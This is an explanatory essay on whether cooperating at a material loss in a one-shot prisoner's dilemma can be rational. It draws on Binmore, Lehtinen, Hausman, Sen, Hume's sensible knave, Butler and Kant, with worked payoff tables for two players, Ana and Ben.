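# Whether it can be rational to cooperate at a material loss when welfare and a clear conscience count

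## The prisoner's dilemma and what "rational" means

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. To explain the idea to an audience of psychologists, Albert Tucker added the name and the familiar story in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal for confessing. The same structure turns up in trade, pollution and the overgrazing of common land.

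CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* notes that people often cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma, both in experiments and in ordinary life. They do so even with strangers they will never meet again, and some say afterwards that they were right to, although they made less money than they could have. Whether they were irrational depends on what counts besides money, particularly whether a clear conscience does, and at least as much on what "rational" means.

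### One game, played once, for dollars

Ana and Ben are strangers who will play once, each choosing in private, and then part. The table gives Ana's payment first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | $6, $6 | $1, $10 |
| **Ana defects** | $10, $1 | $2, $2 |

Ana does not know which of his two choices Ben will make, but she can consider each. If Ben cooperates, she gets $6 for cooperating and $10 for defecting, so defecting is worth $4 more. If he defects, she gets $1 for cooperating and $2 for defecting, so defecting is worth $1 more. Defecting pays better in both cases. Game theorists call an action dominant when it is best for a player whatever the others do. Ben faces the same payoffs and can reason the same way. If both follow this reasoning, they defect and get $2 each, when they could have had $6 each by cooperating.

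For the argument to hold, Ana only has to know her own payments and care about nothing else. She does not have to guess Ben's intentions, believe that he is rational, or know what he stands to earn.

If Ana thinks Ben will cooperate with probability *p*, she expects 1 + 5*p* dollars from cooperating and 2 + 8*p* from defecting, so cooperating costs her 1 + 3*p* dollars. That is $1 if she is sure Ben will defect, $2.50 if she thinks he is equally likely to do either, and $4 if she is sure he will cooperate. Perhaps surprisingly, cooperating costs her more the more she trusts him. Her cooperation is worth $5 to Ben if he cooperates and $8 if he defects. In both cases he gains more than she loses, and the same is true in reverse when Ben cooperates.

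A best reply is the action that pays a player most given the other player's action. In an equilibrium, every player is making a best reply, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from $2 to $1. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can go from $6 to $10 by defecting alone. An outcome where only one player cooperates is not an equilibrium either, because that player would get $2 instead of $1 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would earn more if they both cooperated.

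If a lone defector earns $4 instead of $10 and the other payments stay the same, the game becomes an assurance game. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector, but the best reply to a cooperator is now to cooperate, for $6 rather than $4. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but doubt about what the other will do can prevent it. With these payments, Ana expects to earn more by cooperating whenever she thinks the chance that Ben will cooperate is above one in three.

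The experimenter could reduce the $10 payoff to $4, but Ana's and Ben's own feelings could have the same effect. Someone who would feel six dollars' worth of guilt about taking $10 at a cooperator's expense might rank the outcomes in the first table as if the second set of payments applied. So we need to distinguish the money game, described only by its material payoffs, from the full game, described by everything the players care about, including moral concerns. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma should include guilt from the start.

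### Why repeated play is a different question

If Ana and Ben expect to meet again, cooperating can earn Ana more money than defecting. Suppose Ben will cooperate until Ana first defects and will then defect for good. By defecting now, Ana gains $4 once but loses $4 in every later round, when she gets $2 instead of $6. If each round is followed by another with a probability of at least one half, her expected later losses are at least as large as her gain. Reputation works similarly, with future partners in Ben's place. Under an enforceable contract, a penalty of more than $4 for defecting makes cooperation the dominant action. In all these cases, even a person who cared only about money could have reason to cooperate. Experimenters who want to know whether people care about anything else therefore use anonymous one-shot games, which are played once, with no later round in which to reward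 or punish. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) explains this approach in its review of the research.

Letting the players move in turn does not by itself solve the problem. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would profit from the other's help, but the one who receives help first then has no reason to return it. The other foresees this and withholds help, so both lose their harvests. Likewise, once Ana has cooperated, Ben gets $10 by defecting and only $6 by cooperating.

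Another argument for cooperating also makes no appeal to conscience. If Ben thinks exactly as Ana does, perhaps she should expect him to do whatever she does, and so compare the $6 she gets if both cooperate with the $2 she gets if both defect. The standard reply is that her choice has no effect on his, so defecting still earns her more. This dispute is about how to reason about correlated choices when only the dollars matter, and it does not settle whether anything else should matter.

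### Three meanings of "rational"

People who call defection "the rational choice" may have any of three ideas in mind.

In the narrowest sense, rationality is material self-interest, and a rational person does whatever brings them the most material benefit. The economist Francis Edgeworth made this the starting point of economics in 1881, when he wrote that people are "actuated only by self-interest". Sen (1977) argued against this picture of human beings in *Rational Fools*, and pointed out that Edgeworth did not believe it of people in general. Edgeworth thought the real nineteenth-century man was an "impure egoist", but he considered the assumption good enough for war and trade.

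The second idea is that a person is rational if their preferences are consistent and they act on them. The two main conditions are completeness (of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitivity (someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries also prefers cherries to strawberries). A well-known defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money through a series of trades. If I own *z* and prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, I should be willing to pay a small fee to swap *z* for *y*, then *y* for *x*, then *x* for *z*. I would then own what I started with, minus three fees.

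Consistency in this sense puts no limit on what a person may want. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, state that their definition of a rational individual makes no assumption about the content of her preferences. Sen made the same observation with less approval. On this definition, an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility if each chooses consistently.

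The third idea, the oldest and vaguest, is that being rational means acting on good reasons. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman gives roughly this definition first, but concedes that it is accurate but unhelpful (Hausman 2023, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*). In later work, Sen similarly defined rationality as the discipline of subjecting one's choices, goals and values "to reasoned scrutiny" (quoted in *The New York Review of Books*).

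Acting on good reasons requires more than consistent preferences. Hausman uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. His preferences may be perfectly consistent, but something still seems wrong with them. Full consistency may not be necessary either. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, imagines a woman who cannot say whether she would rather have £10 for certain or a one-in-1,024 chance of a large prize. She still cannot say when the certain sum is £10.01, though she is sure that £10.01 is better than £10. If her two hesitations are recorded as indifference, her preferences break the standard conditions. Yet she hesitates because her desires do not settle the choice, not because she holds a false belief or has made an error of logic.

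Philosophers also disagree about what makes a reason good. Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and only finds the means to ends that our desires supply. On this view, a person with no concern for strangers would have no reason to be kind to Ben unless, for example, they hated feeling guilty. Immanuel Kant held that some reasons bind us regardless of what we want. Neither view requires selfishness, since Hume's "passions" can include concern for others.

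Economists officially define rationality in the second of these three senses, as consistency. In applied work they often also need assumptions about what people want, for instance to explain why people buy less when prices rise. In *Demand and Consumer Choice*, Hausman (2023) identifies such an assumption in the theory of the consumer, separate from rationality. He calls it acquisitiveness: people want larger bundles of goods for themselves, and their preferences do not depend on those of others. "Rational man" becomes "economic man" only with this postulate. Hausman regards it as false but useful for studying markets.

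Assuming that players are self-interested does no harm as long as the assumption is stated. CORE Econ states it by calling defection the dominant strategy "for self-interested players", and Fehr and Charness do so by writing of what "self-interest predicts". Fehr and Charness also conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority. The mistake is to put dollar payoffs in the table and conclude that rational players will defect. Completeness and transitivity do not imply this. It follows only if Ana and Ben care only about their own dollars, which is the point in question.

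### Utility, welfare and money

It is a similar mistake to read "she maximises her utility" as "she does what is best for herself". In modern economics, utility is a number that represents how a person ranks outcomes. Hausman suggests picturing someone who lists all the options on ruled paper, with preferred options on higher lines and ties on the same line. Any numbers that increase from the bottom line to the top can serve as utilities. They do not measure pleasure or advantage. Saying that people maximise utility means only that they rank no available option above the one they choose.

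Suppose a former employer overpays a woman by $300 and will never find out. She sends the money back, although she had plans for it and has to fill in a form at the bank. Returning it gives her no satisfaction, and keeping it would not have troubled her. She would still do the same again, because the money was not hers. She is $300 poorer than if she had kept it, and her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, is no higher and probably a little lower. Yet returning the money has the higher utility, because utility represents her preferences rather than her wealth or welfare, and she ranked returning it first.

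Moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having acted rightly, is part of welfare and includes relief from guilt. If she had felt pleased with herself, or if keeping the money had nagged at her, enough of this satisfaction might have made her better off for returning the $300. An observer who saw only the repayment could not tell whether it had raised or lowered her welfare. Sen calls acting on a principle even when it lowers one's own welfare "commitment".

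Many economists have conflated preference and welfare. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, describes a tradition going back to Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham in which people's market choices are enough to show both what they prefer and how well off they are. Sen himself, as Hausman points out, wrote in the 1970s that the normal use of the word "preference" lets one identify it with being better off. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue against equating the two because people sometimes prefer things for the sake of others, and because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them.

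False beliefs are also a problem for revealed preference, the view that a person's preferences are defined by their choices or can be inferred from them. Romeo could have eloped with Juliet, but he takes poison because he thinks she is dead. As Hausman notes, this does not mean he preferred death to eloping. Likewise, if Ana cooperates because she misread the table, or because she wrongly believes that Ben can retaliate next week, her choice does not show that she would knowingly give up $4 for his sake.

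### What is being asked

If "rational" means pursuing one's material interest, Ana should not cooperate, because the table shows that cooperating costs her between $1 and $4. If her interest covers her whole welfare, the question is whether having an easier conscience than she would after defecting is worth more to her than the 1 + 3*p* dollars she gives up. That is partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one person to the next.

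If "rational" means consistent, it can be rational to cooperate at a material loss, because a person can clearly have coherent preferences, moral concerns included, that rank cooperating first. It is harder to say whether someone with those preferences is still playing a prisoner's dilemma.

If "rational" means acting on good reasons, whether Ana is rational to cooperate depends on whether the rightness of cooperating, or the satisfaction of having done right, is a good enough reason to take the smaller payment, even if her life goes no better for it.

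## Whether adding moral satisfaction changes the game or only its description

Suppose Ana would feel good about having cooperated, whatever Ben did, and would not give up this feeling for less than $5. Ben cares only about his own dollars. The experimenter will pay out the same sums as before, but if we count Ana's feeling as worth 5, each of her payoffs for cooperating in the table rises by 5.

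| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 11, 6 | 6, 10 |
| **Ana defects** | 10, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ana now does better by cooperating, by 1 if Ben cooperates and by 4 if he defects. Ben still does better by defecting. So Ana cooperates, Ben defects, and she gets $1 when she could have had $2. By her own ranking, taking this material loss is not a mistake.

Whether someone who rationally cooperates at a material loss is in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the numbers in the payoff table measure. If they measure dollars, she is in one, and her moral concerns can make cooperating rational. If they include everything she cares about, she is not, because defecting is not her dominant action. On this second reading, rational cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is impossible by definition, so anyone who rationally cooperates must be playing a different game.

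Game theorists officially read the table in the second way. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen notes in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011) that they have always meant payoffs to cover every factor that might motivate the players. Unselfish people can still face a prisoner's dilemma under this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example of two saints who want nothing for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta, the other the children of Bogotá, and each nominates a city to an aid agency. The agency gives most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Assuming the money goes to the cities they name, each saint does better for the children she cares about by naming her own city, whatever the other does. So both name their own city, and the agency gives least.

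Moral concern therefore removes the dilemma only if it is about the choice itself, as Ana's is, or about what happens to the other player, and is strong enough to change the ranking.

### Binmore's argument

The game theorist Ken Binmore forcefully defends the view that nobody can rationally cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he calls the analysis of the game "trivial" and wonders why some scholars feel the need to deny the obvious.

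Ken Binmore's *Playing Fair* (1994), which Lehtinen examines closely, separates modelling a game from analysing it. Modelling means writing down the players' options, information and payoffs, and analysing means working out what players with those payoffs will do. Sympathy, guilt and Sen's commitment all belong in the model. A critic who accepts the payoffs and then objects that a player might cooperate out of conscience is adding a motive that the payoffs should already include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "a disguised way of changing the subject".

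Binmore derives payoffs from choices. To fill in Ana's payoffs, we ask what she would do if she knew that Ben had cooperated. If she would defect, we write a larger number for defecting against a cooperator than for cooperating with one. Then we ask what she would do if she knew that he had defected. If she would defect again, we write a larger number for defecting against a defector than for cooperating with one. If she would defect in both cases, her choice does not depend on what she knows about Ben's, so if she is consistent she will also defect when she does not know what he chose. Binmore thinks it is "nonsense" to say that she defects because defecting has the higher utility, since it has the higher utility only because she would choose it.

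If Ana is consistent and cooperates, she would have answered at least one of the two questions differently, and the resulting table would not have been a prisoner's dilemma. Her cooperation therefore doesn't refute the claim that defection is rational in a prisoner's dilemma. This is why Binmore regards the long argument over whether cooperation is rational as a simple misunderstanding.

The rule about modelling seems right. A theorist who leaves guilt out of the payoffs and then predicts that people prone to guilt will defect has built a bad model and should correct the payoffs. The claim that choices define payoffs is much more doubtful.

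### Why play cannot define the payoffs

Lehtinen accepts the rule but rejects the definition. When Ana and Ben play, an observer sees only one outcome. If both defect, the observer learns nothing directly about how Ana ranks the other three. Ana picks a row, Ben picks a column, and the outcome depends on both, so she never chooses between outcomes. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if she prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but no choice open to her in the game could reveal that preference.

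Lehtinen borrows Hausman's example of Darcy deciding whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy likes acceptance best, not proposing next, and refusal least. Analysing his decision requires knowing this ranking, even though he can never choose between acceptance and refusal, because that choice is Elizabeth's.

Choices in a game can also be misleading about a player's preferences. In another of Lehtinen's examples, one player moves left or right, and a second player then picks the final outcome. If the first player moves right, the second could pick her favourite outcome, worth 3 to her, but he does better for himself by picking one worth 0 to her. If she moves left, he will pick an outcome worth 2 to her. So she moves left. Anyone who inferred that she prefers the outcome worth 2 to the one worth 3 would have her preferences backwards.

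Binmore could reply that payoffs record hypothetical choices made outside the game, and his two questions to Ana suggest that he means this. Lehtinen finds this version more plausible but thinks it proves less. In the game, Ana does not know what Ben has done, so asking what she would choose if she knew describes a different situation. If choices she never faces are relevant, we could also ask whether she would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection. She would, but nobody thinks that this settles how she will play.

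The difference could matter for moral motives, because Ana might feel bound to repay cooperation she has seen but feel no such duty when she can only guess. Economists also adopted revealed preference so that they could rely only on what they observe, and appealing to hypothetical choices gives up that advantage because nobody can observe a choice Ana never makes.

Lehtinen still does not recommend cooperation. If the payoffs in the original table, where defecting was dominant, include everything Ana cares about, she must defect to maximise her expected payoff, however likely Ben is to cooperate. Lehtinen only denies that this is a tautology. Theorists assume that players maximise expected payoffs because the assumption is useful, and a person in a real prisoner's dilemma could violate it, though she would then be irrational by the standard of her own preferences.

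Lehtinen and Binmore thus agree on what a rational player does in the full game, but only Lehtinen allows that someone could cooperate in it by mistake. A consistent cooperator can choose wrongly if payoffs describe something that lies behind her choices, but not if her choices define the payoffs, because then they set the standard they are judged by.

### Payoffs as total evaluations

In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015), Hausman argues that payoffs stand for "total subjective comparative evaluations". These evaluations are comparative because they rank outcomes against each other, and subjective because they are states of mind, which explain choices only in combination with beliefs. They are total because they include everything that bears on the person's choice, so a ranking by enjoyment alone or duty alone would be partial.

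This account treats moral satisfaction as one of many possible influences on preference. The woman who sent back the $300 ranked returning it first, and so would someone who sent it back to stop feeling guilty. We therefore cannot tell from a total ranking that puts cooperation first whether satisfaction is the reason. Sen wanted economists to distinguish such motives by recognising several notions of preference. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), Hausman proposes keeping a single notion and studying the factors that determine it.

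Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, objects that economists need no explicit definition of preference, though he considers Hausman's definition a useful model. If he is right, we can learn even less from a payoff table about why Ana cooperated. On either view, "she cooperated because of the satisfaction" is a claim about Ana's psychology that needs separate evidence.

### Whether any act can be made rational

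Without such evidence, an analyst can defend any choice as rational. If Ana cooperates at a cost of $4, the analyst can say that the satisfaction was worth more than $4 to her. If she defects the next day, the analyst can say it was worth less to her that day. If she tears up her winnings, the analyst can say that tearing them up pleased her more than the money would have. We learn nothing about Ana from this method because it can explain anything she does.

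Some economic writing accepts that any choice is rational if it expresses a preference. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* calls suicide rational from an economic perspective, "because it represents a clearly expressed preference". In that sense, Ana is rational whether she cooperates or defects, so calling her cooperation rational does not defend it.

In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore grants that one can make any behaviour consistent "by including enough parameters in the model", and asks why we should not dismiss the exercise as tautological. He had made a similar complaint in 1996 about backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first. He wrote that any play will fit that method if we may "fill in the payoffs after the event". Lehtinen reasonably asks why Binmore should then be allowed to derive defection in the prisoner's dilemma from a definition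 of the same kind. Lehtinen guesses that Binmore uses the definition only for methods of play that he already considers rational.

An example from Sen shows how payoffs are assigned. A guest takes an apple from a bowl that holds two, but takes nothing from a bowl that holds one. If her options are simply "apple" and "no apple", her choices are inconsistent. Binmore answers that she dislikes taking the last apple, and that the inconsistency disappears if we list taking the last apple as a separate outcome. Lehtinen replies that if we may always redescribe options like this, nobody's choices will ever count as inconsistent. Besides, we can redescribe these options only because we know about manners, which we did not learn from the guest's choices.

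We also cannot wait for an inconsistency before asking about motives. Lehtinen imagines a man who loathes milk but drinks it with his Bedouin hosts because he believes refusing would be very rude. An observer who records only "milk" or "no milk" will find his choices consistent and wrongly expect him to drink milk at home.

Sugden raises a more technical difficulty. The statistician Leonard Savage derived utilities from people's choices between gambles, and his method requires that any consequence can be a prize in any gamble. But we cannot offer Ana "$6, and having kept faith with Ben" as the prize in a coin toss, because a coin toss cannot make it true that she cooperated. The description of the outcome refers to the act that produced it, which Savage's theory does not allow. Sugden makes the argument about a person who wants to keep her resolutions, but it seems to apply equally to one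 who wants to act rightly. A pleasant feeling of the kind a pill might produce could be a prize, but it would not be satisfaction at having acted rightly.

How much this matters depends on the game. In the table at the start of this discussion, Ana prefers to cooperate whatever Ben does, so the order of the outcomes determines her choice and we don't need to know her preferences over gambles. In an assurance game, she has to weigh the chance that Ben will cooperate, so we need to know how much better one outcome is than another. Economists can still write down a number for her satisfaction, but they cannot use Savage's theorem to justify it. Sugden himself says that no axioms are sacrosanct.

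### What would give the claim content

The charge of tautology is fair when an analyst infers moral satisfaction from an act and then uses that satisfaction to explain the same act. The charge no longer holds if there is other evidence for the satisfaction.

An experimenter could measure guilt separately from behavior by asking people, before they know the stakes, how guilty they would feel about defecting. If guilt explains cooperation, those who expect more guilt should cooperate more often. People may flatter themselves in their answers, but the explanation could still turn out to be wrong if their answers don't match what they do.

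Binmore's test is whether a utility function that fits some of a person's choices also predicts their choices in at least some new situations. He thinks economists who include concern for others in utility functions have had no real success at this, partly because people change their behaviour as they gain experience of a game. He suggests instead that newcomers cooperate because they apply a social norm from everyday life, where people meet again. Lehtinen points out that this is a psychological hypothesis too. A single act of cooperation fits either explanation, so to tell them apart we have to look at what the same person does in other games, or after many rounds with new strangers.

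Changing the price of cooperation gives a more exact test. Suppose Ana learns that Ben has cooperated, and she cooperates too, taking $6 when she could have had $10. If she did it for a satisfaction of fixed size, that satisfaction is worth at least $4 to her. If the $10 drops to $9, cooperating costs her only $3, so she should cooperate again. If she takes the $9 instead, no fixed satisfaction can explain both choices. If the $10 rises to $20, she may well defect, but then she should also defect at $25. The economists James Andreoni and John Miller ran this general kind of test by varying what it cost people to give money away.

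Someone who passes the price test has shown that her preferences are stable and that cooperation has a price for her, but not that she cooperates for the satisfaction. A person who simply wanted Ben to have more money could make the same choices, and so could a person who acted on principle until it cost too much. To tell these motives apart, we would need a separate measure of satisfaction, or a situation in which they lead to different actions.

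We also risk counting the same evidence twice. If we assume that Ana is rational and use her cooperation to estimate her payoffs, we cannot then cite her cooperation as evidence that she is rational. Lehtinen makes a similar point about experiments that Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran in small-scale societies. When people do not play as the theory predicts, the theorist may be wrong about the payoffs or about how rational people play, or the players may not be rational. An experiment that assumes the theory in order to measure preferences cannot also test the theory.

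### How much of the dispute is verbal

Much of the disagreement is about which game to call a prisoner's dilemma. People who say that it can be rational to cooperate in one usually mean the game with only money as payoffs. When Binmore denies this, he means the game whose payoffs also include welfare and moral satisfaction. Both can be right about Ana, and what she does, earns and feels is the same whichever payoff table is called a prisoner's dilemma.

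Whether she has the satisfaction is a question of fact. If she does, the dollar table left out part of her game, and adding the 5 corrects it. Otherwise, adding the 5 changes only the description, and she is still in a prisoner's dilemma. We need experiments, not definitions, to find out how many people are like her. Sugden's difficulty is also substantive, because "having acted rightly" may not fit into the standard theory as one more good to set against money.

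The Ana who feels nothing still puts taking the $10 first in her total ranking. A follower of Kant might tell her to cooperate anyway, because she could not want everyone to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as advice to become a different kind of agent. In Hausman's terms, if she took the advice to heart, her total ranking would change, and she would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. This change would show that the principle had influenced her, but not whether it gave her a good reason to cooperate.

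## Whether feeling that one acted rightly is a reason to act

If cooperating would make Ana feel good, it would make her life a little better, so she seems to have a reason to cooperate, just as she has a reason to eat a good meal. But she has this reason only if cooperating gives her that feeling, and some people don't get it. David Hume discussed such a person in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he asked whether people who care about their own happiness do best by performing every moral duty.

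### Hume's sensible knave

Hume thought that most virtues plainly benefit the people who have them. Temperance keeps people healthy, good manners win them company, and kindness is pleasant both to feel and to remember. He allowed one possible exception, justice, by which he meant mainly respecting property and keeping promises. His "sensible knave" is a level-headed person who knows that society could not survive if everyone stole, but that it will survive one undiscovered theft. The knave therefore generally follows the rules but breaks them whenever he can gain by it safely.

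Ana's game gives a knave ideal conditions, because she chooses in private and will never meet Ben again. But in one respect, defecting is harder to excuse than some of the knave's thefts. Hume compared kindness to a wall, which rises with every stone, and justice to a vault, in which each stone would fall without the others, so a single honest act may do no good by itself. Pigden's *A ‘Sensible Knave’?* quotes an early critic, George Gleig, who pointed out that a knave could rob a worthless miser without hurting anyone, and even give the money to the poor. Ana doesn't have that excuse, because Ben ends up $5 or $8 poorer if she defects.

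Hume admitted that it would be "a little difficult" to find an answer that would satisfy the knave. His main reply was that honest people hate treachery too much for any profit to tempt them. To be happy they need "inward peace of mind, consciousness of integrity", and the ability to look back on their conduct with satisfaction. If they cheated, they would gain money but lose something that matters more to their happiness. He added that knaves who mean to cheat only in secret tend to give in to a large temptation, get caught and lose people's trust for good. Even a knave who is never caught, he argued, has given up a character he could respect in exchange for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

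Hume's reply is quite good as an argument to honest people, but the knave is not honest. Pigden observes that Hume limits his claim to people with "ingenuous natures" and to those who feel the importance of a clear conscience. With these limits, the claim is close to a tautology, because it covers only people who already care more about doing right than about money. The warning about overreaching applies only to careless knaves. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) similarly argues that Hume's reply rests on the greater pleasure of a modest, honest life, that it fails, and that Hume knew this. On this reading, he offered it anyway because it is generally true and does good. Hume did write, a few pages earlier, that a man shows "bad grace" if he publishes a theory that leads to dangerous conduct.

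The philosopher Annette Baier thought Hume's reply was exactly what it should be. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* quotes her view that people's true interest depends on their values, and that there is no neutral way to choose between the knave's idea of self-interest and the honest person's. This seems a fair defence of Hume, but on this view the knave may be doing well by his own standards. Hume's early critics could not accept that. William Belsham called the moral feelings a "feeble barrier" and wanted the hope and fear of an afterlife to support them. As Pigden points out, the fact that it would be dreadful if knavery were rational does not show that it is irrational.

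### Whether to want a conscience

*Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* also makes the more basic objection that the question is whether to have a conscience at all, not how to avoid hurting one that has already formed. Hume had considered a similar question about kindness. He asked readers which desires they would choose as the basis of their happiness if they had full power to shape their own character.

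For Ana, the answer depends on how her conscience works. If cooperating always gives her satisfaction worth 5, she expects 6 + 5*p* from cooperating, where *p* is the chance that Ben cooperates. Without a conscience, she would defect and expect 2 + 8*p*. The conscience therefore makes her better off by 4 − 3*p*, which is at least 1.

Now suppose her conscience gives her no pleasure when she cooperates, but would make her feel guilt worth 5 if she defected. She still cooperates whatever Ben does, because cooperating is better for her by the same amount as before. But she can expect only the 1 + 5*p* dollars, which is 1 + 3*p* less than she would expect as a knave. Once she has this conscience, she has good reason to act on it, but in this game she would have been better off without it.

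The two Anas make the same choices, and Hume's remark that honest people would be miserable if they cheated is true of both. To learn whether a conscience makes people happier on the whole, we would have to measure how happy they are.

### Butler's argument about pleasure

Both calculations treat the feeling as something Ana buys with her dollars. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, gave a reason to doubt that such pleasures usually work this way in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. Stewart (2020), in *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism*, notes that Hume restated Butler's central argument without crediting him.

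Butler observed that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure comes from getting something we already wanted. Similarly, Hume wrote that someone with no vanity takes no delight in praise. Ana would presumably not enjoy having cooperated unless she already wanted Ben to do well or wanted to do the right thing.

Some people say that Ana must be selfish, because the pleasure is hers. Butler replied that every desire belongs to the person who has it, so by this usage every action would count as self-love. We would then need new words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates their own advantage from someone who runs "upon certain ruin" to save a friend. People also ruin themselves for revenge, and few would call such an act prudent because it was satisfying.

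Many philosophers have thought that this argument refutes psychological hedonism, the theory that the only thing we want for its own sake is our own pleasure. Elliott Sober disagrees, as Tilley (2018) explains in *Butler's Stone*, because even if the pleasure comes after the desire, the expectation of pleasure could come before it and cause it. Ana might want to cooperate only because she expects to enjoy it.

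The eighteenth-century judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap by arguing that if the pleasure depends on the desire, nobody can expect the pleasure until they have the desire. Tilley judges this argument unsound too, and there is a simple counterexample. A man with no interest in football may expect that once he is in the stadium he will want one side to win and will enjoy it if they do, so he expects the pleasure before he has the desire.

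Tilley nevertheless thinks that Butler's argument undermines a common argument for hedonism. Ana's pleasure at having cooperated does not show that she cooperated to get it, since she would feel the same pleasure if she had acted for Ben's sake. Some pleasures also require no prior desire. Tilley points out that people can enjoy a cool breeze without having wanted one. Butler's argument therefore does not settle whether Ana acted for the feeling, and we need some other way to find out.

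### A pill that gives the same feeling

Suppose the experimenter offers Ana a harmless pill that will give her exactly the feeling she would have had after cooperating. She can take the pill, defect and keep the extra money. If she cares only about money and the feeling, the payoffs are now as follows, with Ana's listed first:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 11, 6 | 6, 10 |
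| **Ana defects and takes the pill** | 15, 1 | 7, 2 |

If she takes the pill, each of her payoffs is the original dollar payment plus 5, so she is back in a prisoner's dilemma. If she would refuse the pill and cooperate anyway, she must want something besides money and the feeling of having acted rightly.

This test relies on the distinction between wanting something solely as a means to something else and wanting it for its own sake, which Sober and David Sloan Wilson draw in a book that Brunero discusses. If Ana wanted to cooperate solely as a means to the feeling, she would no longer want to cooperate once the pill supplied it.

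A hedonist could reply that Ana is disgusted by the thought of cheating Ben and then drugging herself, and that she refuses the pill to escape the disgust. This is possible, although avoiding the disgust would have to be worth more to her than the money. But if she does not care about Ben or about doing right, it is hard to see why the plan should disgust her.

Her answer is also harder to interpret if she accepts the pill. Perhaps her concern for Ben is worth 3 to her and the feeling is worth 2. Together they outweigh the $4 that cooperating costs her when he cooperates. With the pill she gets the 2 in any case, and her concern for Ben alone is not enough, so she defects. The feeling was necessary for her cooperation, but it was not her only motive. A cleaner test would give her the pill whatever she does. If she still cooperates, she cannot be doing it for the feeling, because she gets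 the feeling either way.

To give Ana the satisfaction of having acted rightly, and not just a warm glow, the pill would also have to make her believe that she had cooperated. She might refuse such a pill because she hates being deceived, whatever she feels about Ben, or because she wants to be someone who cooperated, which is still a wish about herself.

### The circularity objection

Ana's satisfaction cannot be what makes her action right, because it depends on her believing that she acted rightly. Kant gave a classic version of this objection in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797). He agreed that people who have done a hard duty feel a peace that may well be called happiness, but he rejected the view that this happiness is their real motive for doing it. People can expect the happiness only if they already regard the act as their duty. If they regard it as their duty only because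 they expect the happiness, the explanation is circular.

Suppose Ana thinks cooperating is right only if it makes her better off. If she believes it is right, her satisfaction will outweigh the money she gives up, so her belief will be true. If she believes it is not right, she will get no satisfaction and will only lose money, so that belief will also be true. She therefore has no basis for choosing between the two beliefs. The same reasoning would justify defecting, or almost anything else, for someone who would be proud enough of it.

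Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, finds a similar circle for a person who wants nothing but pleasure. On the theory he uses, we are pleased only if we want something to be true and believe that it is. Someone who wanted only to be pleased would have to believe they were pleased before they could be pleased. Dietz argues that a rational person would have trouble forming this belief, because they would first need evidence for it.

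Ana avoids the circularity if she has other grounds for judging that cooperating is right. She might think it right because Ben gains more than she loses, or because she promised him she would. Her satisfaction then depends on a judgement she reached without relying on that satisfaction. She can count it as an additional reason to cooperate, much as a doctor who treats the sick because they need it can also count her enjoyment of the work.

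The additional reason matters most to someone who already thinks that cooperating is right but wonders whether it would leave them worse off. Butler wrote that when we "sit down in a cool hour", we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not unhappy. He also pointed out that giving money away always leaves us with less money but not necessarily less enjoyment. A satisfaction worth 5 would be enough to decide the question for Ana, but only because she had already decided, for other reasons, that cooperating was right.

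Whether Ana can act for the sake of the feeling and still get it depends on what she would be satisfied about. Someone who sends back $300 only to stop feeling guilty can succeed, because the relief comes from having returned the money. But if Ana's satisfaction comes from having acted out of duty, she cannot get it by acting for the satisfaction, unless she deceives herself about why she acted. Kant's objection is therefore much stronger against pride in one's own virtue than against relief from guilt.

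### Caring about one's own virtue

In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Bernard Williams considers a man who refuses to kill someone, although others will then kill that person and several more. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, might accuse him of letting more people die to keep his own hands clean. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described such people as having "a possessive attitude" towards their own virtue. Williams calls this the charge of moral self-indulgence and asks exactly what is wrong with the people it fits.

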